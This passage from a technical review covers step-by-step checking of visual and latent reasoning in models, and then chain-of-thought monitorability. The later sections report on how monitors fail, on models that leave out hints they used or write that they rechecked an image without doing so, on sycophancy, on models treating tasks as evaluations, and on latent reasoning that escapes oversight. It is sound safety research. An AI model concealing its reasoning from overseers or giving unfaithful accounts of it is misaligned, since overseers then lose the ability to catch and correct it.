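| Abstract visual puzzles | Mixed, depending on the model | Help after reinforcement learning (thin) | No gain without training | No gain (thin) |
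| Folding, rotation and hidden views | Need more training examples than pictures for folding (thin) | No gain on rotation (thin) | Help after training; unreliable without it | — |
| Mazes and sliding pieces | Work well when positions come as text | Mixed | Mixed; video solves some small mazes | — |
| Moving and colliding objects | — | — | Help after training (thin) | — |
| Whether an object would fit | — | — | Gain may not come from the picture (thin) | — |

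## Whether steps can be separated, checked and corrected

When a model gets a long problem wrong, it helps to find the faulty step and fix it without starting again. Whether this is possible depends on how decomposable the reasoning is, which comes down to four tests:

- **Boundaries:** can one say where a step ends and the next begins?
- **Judgement:** can one tell whether a step is right without redoing the whole solution?
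- **Replacement:** can one swap in a better step and have the model continue from there?
- **Credit:** can training reward or penalise one step separately from the rest?

The written solution to the grid puzzle passes all four tests. Each line describes a move of one cell, and anyone can check "(2,1) -> (1,2)" against the rule. A reader can correct that line without changing the other three, and training could penalise only that line.

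### Why small steps help

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) trace the benefit of intermediate steps to the data a model learns from. Suppose someone asks about the climate of France's capital. Encyclopedia pages about countries name their capitals, and pages about cities describe their climates, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "Paris" can combine two facts that appear often in its training data.

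In symbols, if $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, then

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)$$

Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are yes-or-no variables, and each has a 90% chance of matching the one before. The true chance that $C$ matches $A$ is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. Prystawski and colleagues prove a theorem about models that train only on neighbouring pairs in such a chain, with a penalty that pulls every estimate towards 0.5. If such a model estimates the chance that $C$ matches $A$ directly, it gives 0.5, because the two never appear together in its training data. If the penalty has pulled its estimates for neighbours down to 0.8, going through $B$ gives 0.68, which is closer to the true 0.82. Prystawski and colleagues call this advantage the *reasoning gap*.

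They also trained small transformers on networks of 100 variables. Each training example contained only a cluster of nearby variables, and certain strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models estimated one member of such a pair from the other more accurately when they first generated the variables in between, even when they had to choose those variables themselves. Generating irrelevant variables didn't help. The advantage largely disappeared when each example contained nearly all the variables. This suggests that intermediate steps help when the training data show each link between two variables but not the two variables together.

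Chaining also has a cost, because every step can fail. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, the whole chain is right only $0.95^{10}\approx60\%$ of the time. Now add a checker that catches half the errors, and suppose that one retry always fixes an error it catches:

$$(0.95+0.05\times0.5)^{10}\approx0.78$$

If retries are only as reliable as first attempts, the step-by-step checker raises accuracy to 77%. A checker that caught half of the wrong final answers and had the model redo the whole solution once would reach about 72%. It would also add an average of two steps per problem, compared with a quarter of a step for the step-by-step checker.

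### Checking written steps

The boundaries between steps in a written solution are partly a matter of convention. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) cuts solutions at paragraph breaks, while *When2Think* (2026) describes a scheme that looks for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The text after a cut is easy to replace wherever the cut falls. For example, *Think Less, Locally* keeps a solution up to a chosen paragraph and has the model write a shorter continuation.

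Grading each step is called *process supervision*. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made an influential case for it in 2023, using human labels on the steps of written mathematics solutions. A *process reward model* automates the grading by scoring the latest step, given the question and the solution so far. Developers can use the scores for training or to pick the best of several solutions.

*VisualPRM* (2025) extended this to problems with images. Its 8-billion-parameter grader raised the accuracy of InternVL2.5-78B, an open VLM, by 5.9 points over seven benchmarks, and it picked better solutions than a majority vote over the answers. The project also released VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people marked each step. Later graders have improved on VisualPRM but still make many mistakes. The scores below are macro-F1 out of 100, which averages how well a grader identifies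 wrong steps and how well it identifies right ones.

| Grader | Score on VisualProcessBench |
|---|---|
| VisualPRM | 62.0 |
| RelPRM | 66.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to grade | 67.1 |
| EVPV-PRM | 67.5 |
| VRPRM | 69.2 |

VRPRM, from Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *VRPRM*, writes out its own reasoning before it scores a step.

VisualPRM, a model that scores reasoning steps, mostly makes mistakes about what the picture shows. *RelPRM* (Gui, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested it on right and wrong versions of one calculation and one visual claim from each of 100 questions. VisualPRM scored the right calculation higher in 95% of pairs, but the right visual claim higher in only 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one triangle problem, changing 20 cos 60° = 10 to 11 cut the step's score from 0.82 to 0.04, but wrongly calling the side next to the marked angle the "opposite" side raised the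 score from 0.92 to 0.96.

Gui and colleagues blame the training labels. VisualPRM's developers obtained these by having a model continue from each step many times and recording how often it reached the right answer. This method measures whether a step is useful rather than whether it's true. For example, if an arrow points from A to B and a step claims the reverse, later steps may never use the claim, so the continuations succeed and the false step gets a good label.

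RelPRM instead learns from computer-drawn scenes, where every fact is available to a program. The program also edits the scenes. If it moves a square from the left of a circle to the right, the score for "the square is on the left" should fall, while the scores for unrelated claims should stay the same. With this training, the grader correctly ranked 82% of the visual pairs and 97% of the calculations.

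Judging a step alone also requires deciding how to treat errors inherited from earlier steps. Suppose a model misreads a filled cell as (2,2) and then correctly applies the rotation rule to it. RelPRM labels the second step as right because it follows from the first. This identifies where the error began, but a solution can have almost all its steps labeled right and still be wrong.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, separate misreading from bad inference more explicitly. Their system, EVPV, has the model state the visual fact that each step relies on, such as "the radius is 2". A second model reads the facts from the image independently, and the system compares the two lists. If $p_j$ is the support for the $j$-th of $M$ claims, the reliability of the solution is

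$$r=\exp\Big(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log(\epsilon+p_j)\Big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids the logarithm of zero. Support of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 gives about 0.34, although the ordinary average is 0.62, so one badly misread fact is enough to lower the result. When $r$ is low, EVPV moves the scores of all steps that rely on the image towards neutral. That is a weakness for decomposition, because a misreading in one step also discounts visual steps that are perfectly sound.

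When EVPV's grader chose among eight solutions, three sizes of InternVL2.5 scored 8.8 to 9.8 points higher than with a single attempt. With VisualPRM's grader, the gains on the same tests were 6.3 to 8.9 points. The independent facts matter to EVPV's grader, since shuffling them lowered its score on VisualProcessBench from 67.5 to 59.8, below the 62.1 it reached with no facts.

A rule can sometimes replace the grader. In *StructReward*, Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) train a VLM to number its steps and put each result in a box. A program matches the boxed results, in order, with those of a reference solution. If the final answer is right, the reward rises with the share that match. A correct answer receives a reward of 1.21 if every step matches and 0.35 if none do, and padding the solution with extra steps lowers the share. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 points over the original Qwen3-VL models,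 though the recipe also included other training. The reward measures agreement with one solution, so a model that finds a different valid route gets a lower reward. The rule checks each step, but GRPO receives only the total reward and applies it to every word.

A model can also describe the whole problem in text and correct that description as it works. *Vis2State* (2026) has a model turn a visual puzzle into an explicit state, which a program then works on. If something looks wrong, the model can inspect the image again and change the state without discarding the program. This beat ordinary text CoT by 8.1 to 15.5 points on four benchmarks, although some of that gain may come from using a program to do the computing.

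### Giving vectors steps

A block of latent tokens has only the boundaries that its designers impose. Most systems produce a fixed number of vectors, and nothing guarantees that each vector holds one step. Coconut's staged training at least starts from written steps, but the vectors don't have to follow the divisions between those steps.

Credit is harder still, because latent tokens lack the probabilities that reinforcement learning needs. Monet supplies them with a bell curve of fixed width. You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, measure the width instead. They run the network several times with different parts randomly switched off, which gives slightly different vectors with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A vector $h$ with $d$ numbers then gets the score

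$$-\frac{\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac d2\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

They also train the model to decide when to stop, so that it uses more vectors on harder problems. The benefit was mostly more varied answers. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B with CODI barely rose on a single attempt, from 55.2% to 55.3%, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right rose from 67.5% to 70.3%. *Thinking on the Fly* (2025) uses a similar bell curve at test time, adjusting the vectors for each question without changing the model's weights.

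These methods make training possible, but they give every vector in a solution the same credit. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) separates credit for the latent reasoning from credit for the answer. It samples several answers from the same latent thought and credits the thought with their average reward, so a thought that leads to three right answers out of four gets 0.75. Each answer is rewarded or penalised on its own. The thought's score has the same limitation as the labels for VisualPRM, since it measures whether a thought leads to right answers and not whether its content is correct.

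*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids assigning probabilities to vectors. Its model, SWITCH, writes one special token to enter latent mode and another to leave it. Reinforcement learning with GRPO adjusts the probabilities of these tokens and of ordinary words, and the training signal reaches the vectors through the words that follow. Built on Qwen3-8B, SWITCH scored 66.7% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, before reinforcement learning and 79.3% after it. A text model without reinforcement learning scored 80.6%, so the result shows that the training works but not that vectors are better than words. SWITCH still wrote about 1,700 tokens per problem, compared with 2,100 for the text model.

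The markers made it easier to experiment on individual vectors. Yang and colleagues found that the latent computation affected the answer but was concentrated in the first transition after the model entered latent mode. A block of several vectors may therefore contain only one step that matters. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), however, trained a chess model to reason in latent tokens and found no evidence that the model relied on their content, before or after reinforcement learning.

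*CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), built on Qwen3-VL-8B, is the most direct attempt to give each vector its own step. It divides a written solution into three parts and reasons with three vectors, called latent tokens. During training, a small language model, the *decoder*, receives a latent token and must write the next part of the solution. Training on the decoder's errors also updates the main model, which pushes each latent token to contain what the next step needs. A second loss works in the other direction, bringing the decoder's hidden state for a written part close to the corresponding latent token. A third trains a small network to predict each latent token from the one before.

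This supervision raised CoLT's average over four benchmarks from 63.6% without the three losses to 68.0% with only the first and 74.8% with all three. Using more than three latent tokens lowered the score. Over eight benchmarks, CoLT averaged 79.1%, compared with 75.7% for Qwen3-VL reasoning in text, and was about ten times as fast.

The comparison with text is less convincing than the one between versions of CoLT. The text model seems to be the original Qwen3-VL, without CoLT's extra training. CoLT's biggest gain was on ChartQA, where it scored 74.7% and the text model scored 65.1%. But Hu and colleagues list 86.6% on that test for InternVL3, a model of the same size, so their test set-up may have lowered the text model's score.

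CoLT drops the decoder after training, so users don't normally see any written steps. When Hu and colleagues put it back for two mathematics problems, it produced sensible steps in the right order. They didn't test whether replacing a latent token with a corrected one would change the answer.

### Reading moves from pictures

Separate pictures are easy to tell apart, but a step is the change from one picture to the next. *Visual Planning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a program to infer the move from each pair of maze drawings, then rewards the model for that move. The penalty for an impossible move is five times as large as the reward for progress. Because each reward applies to a single new picture, it assigns credit to individual steps better than most rewards for text do. Training with this reward raised the share of perfect solutions across three navigation tasks from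 56.1% to 80.6%. A different model, fine-tuned to plan in words, reached 53.6%.

This works because a maze has few legal moves and a program can recognise them. In *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, however, Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against scoring moves by comparing them with a single reference solution. A route that shares nine of ten moves with the reference but runs into a wall would score 90%, while a valid route that differs from the reference would score badly. They instead use a solver to check whether the whole sequence works.

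The experiments also test whether supplying correct intermediate pictures helps. On 20 easy car-park puzzles, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 2 when it reasoned in text and 13 when it received a correct picture after each move. It solved none of the medium or hard puzzles either way. Part of the gain may come from a hint in the procedure, which stopped once the model had made as many moves as the shortest solution needs.

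Redrawing a picture to correct one part can change other parts, whereas correcting one line of a written solution leaves the other lines intact. *GenPuzzle* (2026) notes that a plausible picture can alter the puzzle unnoticed, so it checks both the solution and whether the model preserved what it should have. In the grid puzzle, a checker would have to make sure that no fifth cell had appeared.

These changes accumulate, which is called *drift*. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) had image models set a clock forward an hour, turn the whole clock upside down and then rotate the minute hand. The later pictures from two of the models, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 and HunyuanImage-3.0, gradually lost their structure. Cars similarly vanished between steps in the Rush Hour puzzles of Zeller and colleagues.

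One safeguard is to check each picture before using it. *ETCHR* (2026) has the VLM check whether an edited image contains the information needed to answer the question, and reverts to the original image if it doesn't. Keeping the stages separate also makes failures easier to diagnose. It allowed Yu and colleagues to trace most failures to the hint and fewer to the drawing.

Video has no natural boundaries between steps, so a checker has to choose which frames to inspect. *VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested video models on 50 tasks in which the process matters. Veo 3.1's last frame was right in 66% of its clips, but the whole clip was right in only 30%. For Sora 2, the figures were 70% and 24%. In a generated video from *V-ReasonBench* (2025), a mouse reached the cheese in a maze by going through solid walls.

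The pass rate also depends on how many frames the judge sees. On VIPER's full benchmark, 28% of Veo's clips passed when GPT-5 judged one frame every two seconds, 20% at one frame per second and 15% at two frames per second. More frames reveal more real errors, but they also give the judge more chances to be wrong. *V-ReasonBench* describes VLMs as unreliable judges of intermediate frames and favors tasks in which any error along the way would make the final frame wrong.

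### Checking where a model looked

When an intermediate step is attention, a checker can see which region the model attended to but not what it concluded from that region. A written box around a street sign is easy to check and replace, but it doesn't show what the model inferred from the sign. In the grid puzzle, a checker could confirm that the model attended to (2,1), but not that it then worked out (1,2).

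*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a *perceptual failure*, the model doesn't extract the evidence it needs. In a *process failure*, it has the evidence but gives an answer that doesn't follow from it. A misplaced box suggests a perceptual failure, but a well-placed box doesn't rule out either kind, because a model can attend to tiny letters and still misread them.

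### What separate steps might cost

Some proposed advantages of vectors and pictures come from not dividing the work into separate steps. If a vector holds several possible next steps, forcing it to represent one written step could discard the alternatives. Xu and colleagues similarly describe planning in pictures as a holistic process, which the model carries out without describing its moves in words.

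*Beyond Imitation* (2026) offers some evidence for this concern. There are many correct ways to write out the same solution, and a latent model that learns to imitate one of them may settle on a poor strategy. The paper suggests that SIM-CoT, which ties latent tokens closely to written steps, leaves too little room for exploration during reinforcement learning. The paper's own method is less restrictive, since it decodes the latents during training and rewards them only for being consistent with each other.

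A separable step can contain more than one claim. If a model searches a network in parallel and writes out each layer as a list, a checker can verify the whole list against the network's links. The evidence for such searches inside vectors comes mainly from small models trained from scratch, whereas CoLT became much more accurate when its vectors had to correspond to written steps. But CoLT was tested on ordinary questions about images, charts and science, so its results don't show what would happen on a problem that requires considering many alternatives at once.

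A developer can also judge a whole vector by the answers it produces, as *Latent Thought Credit* does. This is enough to make bad vectors less likely during training, but it doesn't show which part of a vector was wrong or what a corrected one would contain.

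## Whether people can read the reasoning

A developer can train a hidden vector by the answers it leads to, without knowing what it contains. But once a model is in use, its actions may do harm before anyone has judged them. If the model writes out its plan first, an overseer can read the plan and step in. The overseer is typically another AI model, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute.

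*Monitorability* is the degree to which such an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning and actions. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an overseer may need to catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies.

### The safety case for words

The best-known argument for readable reasoning is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They call monitoring written reasoning a unique but fragile opportunity. Like every known form of oversight, it misses some misbehaviour, so they recommend using it alongside other methods. They also ask developers to consider how their design decisions will affect this kind of monitoring.

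The argument is that a transformer can complete only a limited number of dependent steps in one pass, so a longer chain of reasoning has to go through the written text, where an observer can read it. Korbak and colleagues add that the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, typically take advanced planning, so a model capable of them would probably have to write down part of its plan. Sheffield and colleagues similarly argue that a model could consider many strategies in parallel within a pass, but that developing and revising any one of them takes a series of steps.

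This argument doesn't cover harms that take little thought, such as a biased judgement. To notice those, an observer depends on the model writing down more than it needs to.

Training gives some reason to expect that a model's written reasoning will reflect how it reaches its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and doesn't punish the model for anything it writes on the way. It therefore favours reasoning that helps the model reach the answer, whether or not it looks good to a reader.

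That advantage depends on developers not grading the reasoning itself. OpenAI once graded it by accident, then investigated and concluded that this probably hadn't affected monitorability much. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists direct training of this kind as one of four threats to monitorability. The other three are that the text could drift away from legible English, that training on other goals could change it indirectly, and that developers could switch to reasoning in hidden vectors.

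### What monitors can predict from text

OpenAI tested how much an observer learns from written reasoning, using 13 evaluations with 24 environments. They are of three kinds:

- *Intervention* tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning of why the model's behaviour changed.
- *Process* tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to detect which one the model took.
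- *Outcome-property* tests use something measurable about the output, such as whether a program cheats to earn its reward. The monitor has to predict this from the model's reasoning or actions.

The results use a score called G-mean², which in its standard form is

$$\text{G-mean}^2=\text{sensitivity}\times\text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

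In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more time to think also helped, especially when it could read the reasoning.

Model size also mattered. OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal ability on mathematics, science and coding. A small model that wrote out a lot of reasoning could roughly match a large model that wrote little, and was easier to monitor. Using the small model takes more computation and gives slightly lower ability, which OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. However, the company trained each model only once, and one was clearly off the trend.

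In these tests, monitorability rose early in two large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. OpenAI warned that two runs can't rule out a decline at much larger scales.

### What the text leaves out

Monitors did badly on Scruples, which tests whether they can detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its behaviour to please the user. A model doesn't need a long chain of reasoning to agree with someone, so it can do so without writing down its real reason.

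Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic had measured such omissions earlier, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints to the answer into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. These are older models, and following a hint is easy, so the result doesn't contradict the argument about long plans. But it does mean that a monitor can't conclude something had no influence just because the text doesn't mention it.

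Asking the model a follow-up question recovers some of the missing information. OpenAI kept the original reasoning and answer in the context and then asked, for example, whether the model had used the hint in a meaningful way. Monitors did better when they could read the reasoning this question prompted, especially if the model had reasoned little the first time. They gained less from the follow-up answer alone. OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question and calls the results preliminary.

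A VLM may also write that it is checking the image again without doing so, as the VisualSwap tests found.

Familiar words may also carry an unfamiliar meaning. To test for this, researchers can have a second model reword the reasoning and the first model continue from the new version. If the first model's behaviour stays the same, it probably wasn't relying on the exact wording. Sheffield and colleagues cite one study in which rewording moderately lowered performance, and one reason was that it removed hedging words. They also cite Anthropic tests in which a Claude model coped with some rewording after being trained to do so.

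Passing this test wouldn't prove that readers understand the text. Levy and colleagues' toy program adds 10 to the numbers it writes down. Someone could rewrite every sentence around those numbers without affecting the program, and people would still misread the numbers.

### The dispute over Astra

The threat from hidden reasoning became a public controversy on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim explains that this looping is commercially attractive because it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model, but it also makes the model less reliant on writing down intermediate results.

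Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Marcus (2026) argued in *Red Alert* that such techniques could make monitoring difficult or impossible. The criticism was sharper because OpenAI's models had recently been involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people thought that better monitoring of the models' reasoning could have stopped it much sooner.

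Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring written reasoning. He cited Astra's depth, which is at most twice GPT-4's, as evidence that OpenAI can still monitor it. GPT-4, from 2023, couldn't do much in a single step, so Astra should still have to write down much of any long chain of reasoning.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Astra reasons mainly in hidden vectors. A system like Coconut that ran for 1,000 latent steps would have 1,000 times the opaque serial depth of a single pass, far more than a factor of two. Looping also need not increase depth. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of replacing a 120-layer model with 60 layers that run twice.

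But a factor of two is large compared with ordinary progress. The depth of openly released models has hardly grown in recent years, and Sheffield and colleagues estimate that doubling it through looping would match years of normal scaling. Outsiders also don't know the depth of closed models, so they can't check Pachocki's comparison.

Some critics object to even small steps in this direction. They want a norm that companies never give up monitorability for performance, and Hashim reports that they saw Astra as violating it. Pachocki had himself warned against a race into unmonitorability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Under a European Union code of practice, developers file such reports with the EU's AI Office.

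Depth is only an upper limit on what a model can do without writing, so it doesn't show whether Astra is harder to monitor. In OpenAI's own tests, which address that question more directly, Astra's written reasoning was less monitorable than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sheffield and colleagues call the drop substantial. They say its cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

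### Solving more without writing

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined which parts of a model's development affect monitorability. Pachocki was one of the study's senior authors. It measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model reasons when it can't write any intermediate steps and by how much control it has over its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) had found that this control was low, but the November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase it.

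On the first measure, some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, and so did lower *perplexity* in the base model, the model before later training. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the next-token loss, so a lower value means the model predicts text better. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8.

A plausible reason for the link is that getting better at prediction sometimes means getting better at unwritten reasoning. For example, if a text contains "57 × 38 =" followed by the product, with no working, a model can predict that number reliably only if it can multiply within its layers.

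draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated. The post asks all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task their models can complete without written steps, as OpenAI has done. A correlation alone doesn't show that better prediction causes the change, because developers often improve several things at once. If it does, written reasoning will become less informative through ordinary progress, even if nobody adopts latent tokens.

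OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. This fits the company's earlier finding about small and large models. A larger model can work out more of a problem within its layers, so it has to write down fewer intermediate results.

Other organisations report the same trend. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, used UK AISI's pre-release tests of leading models to track several properties that monitoring depends on. Many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it warned about the problem in May.

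### Making the text more informative

One response is to train for monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards written reasoning for its mutual information with the model's own output. Suppose a model accepts half of all requests and refuses the rest. The mutual information is 1 bit if the reasoning always reveals which it will do, and 0 if the reasoning reads the same in both cases.

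Calculating this reward requires no human labels or monitor. Rewarding the model during training for satisfying a particular monitor would make that monitor's approval less meaningful.

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it. The method made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three. In models without this problem, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

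Reasoning can be informative about the output and still be incomplete. If a model follows a hint to answer C and writes a convincing argument for C, a reader can predict the answer perfectly without learning about the hint. Mutual information also doesn't require ordinary language, since numbers with 10 added to them carry as much information as the originals. The improvement in monitoring is therefore better evidence for the method than its reward is.

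### Turning hidden states into text

Another response is to read the hidden states directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two language models that they train together. The first turns a hidden state into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description:

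```
hidden state  ->  description in words  ->  rebuilt hidden state
```

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one model describes a hidden state in words and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from that description. If the description leaves out something important, the second model can't rebuild the vector accurately. Checking the description therefore doesn't require knowing in advance what the hidden state means. The paper presents the method as an advance on earlier tools, whose output was itself hard to interpret.

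The descriptions can reveal things that a model doesn't write. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that on 26% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating the task as an evaluation. According to the commentary, descriptions can also contain false claims and depend on the layer examined, so even a recurring theme needs independent confirmation. Rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions would make them less useful for audits.

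The training goal can also lead to errors. If a detail makes up only a small part of the vector, omitting it will hardly affect the reconstruction, even when the answer depends on it. In the grid puzzle, a description might mention an L-shape in the top two rows but not which side its foot is on. Sheffield and colleagues point out that if training rewards accurate reconstruction strongly enough, the text can instead become an arbitrary code for the vector's numbers, and its words may no longer mean what they appear to mean.

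A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out individual concepts rather than sentences. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change to each number in an earlier vector would change each number in a later one. For each layer, the lens averages many such tables into one and uses it to translate that layer's hidden states into likely words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar hidden states, fitting a table to each group and largely discarding the groups that gave poor results. Their version more reliably found the intermediate values that a model used in its reasoning, although they present this as an early result.

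Anthropic already monitors its production systems using tools that turn internal activity into text. Lindsey says the company needs these tools more urgently now that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Fully understanding a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, so his team has shifted towards methods that could help with safety within about 18 months. The team doesn't yet consider the monitors reliable enough to be a primary defence.

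### Reading latent steps

If tools like these worked well on latent tokens, much of the safety argument for reasoning in words would disappear. Some attempts have been encouraging. Hao and colleagues decoded intermediate values of a calculation from one of Coconut's vectors, and Hu and colleagues' decoder produced sensible steps from CoLT's vectors. DiffusionGemma is a language model that refines a draft in rounds and passes hidden vectors from each round to the next. Sheffield and colleagues report that Google DeepMind researchers who studied the model can often work out what these vectors encode.

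Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless doubt that such methods can fully replace written reasoning, and expect them to become less effective as models grow. Models that reason at length in vectors may follow several lines of thought at once or use concepts that people have no words for. A decoder that must produce one ordinary sentence would then leave out much of the content.

CoLT is also an unusually easy case because its training required each vector to help a decoder write the next step. Coconut's training had no such requirement, but it used written solutions to short problems. Neither result shows that a decoder could read a long chain of vectors shaped only by rewards for correct answers.

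A fluent decoding can also be misleading, because a language model can write a plausible next step from the question alone, and the sentence might depend little on the vector. Keeping the question but replacing the vector with one from a different question would help to reveal this, since the sentence should change if it depends on the vector.

Latent visual tokens may contain little that people can read, since Viveiros and colleagues found that the generated latents rarely matched the correct picture. If a model doesn't use its latents to reach an answer, even decoding them perfectly wouldn't explain that answer.

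### Looking at pictures and attention maps

Anyone can look at a generated picture, but Sheffield and colleagues accept images as readable steps only under certain conditions. The model must have learned to produce them from images that people understand, and it must use them in that way when it reasons. Training also must not adjust the picture's numbers directly to make them more useful to the next step, because the picture could then come to hold arbitrary content unrelated to how it looks. As far as Sheffield and colleagues know, ChatGPT meets these conditions because it only transforms the user's images in its reasoning and doesn't generate new ones.

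These conditions make it more likely that a picture means what it appears to mean, but they don't show which part of it the model used. A drawing of a car park shows every car's position, colour and angle, and a monitor can't tell which of these the next move depends on, whereas a written step such as "the red car blocks the exit" makes a single claim. In Zeller and colleagues' car-park puzzles, a model's words and pictures were often inconsistent about whether it had found the solution, so a monitor that saw only one of them could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

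OpenAI's standard applies to pictures as well as text. A monitor would see only a model's drawings and have to predict something about the model's behaviour, such as which route it will choose or whether it relied on a hint in the input image. The monitor's score would show how much the drawings reveal about that behaviour, which checking whether each drawing is correct would not show.

An attention map gives a monitor even less information than a drawing. Like a bounding box, it shows at most where the model looked, not what it concluded, and a large attention weight may have had no effect on the answer.

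Suppose the model draws the rotated L correctly in the grid puzzle and must then name the column of the only filled cell in the second row. The drawing shows column 1, and the attention map is brightest on that cell, but the model answers "column 3". A monitor can see that the answer is wrong, but can't tell whether the model misread its drawing or ignored it and relied on a mistaken result in its hidden states. If the model had written "the filled cell is (2,3)" before answering, the monitor would at least have a specific false claim to investigate.
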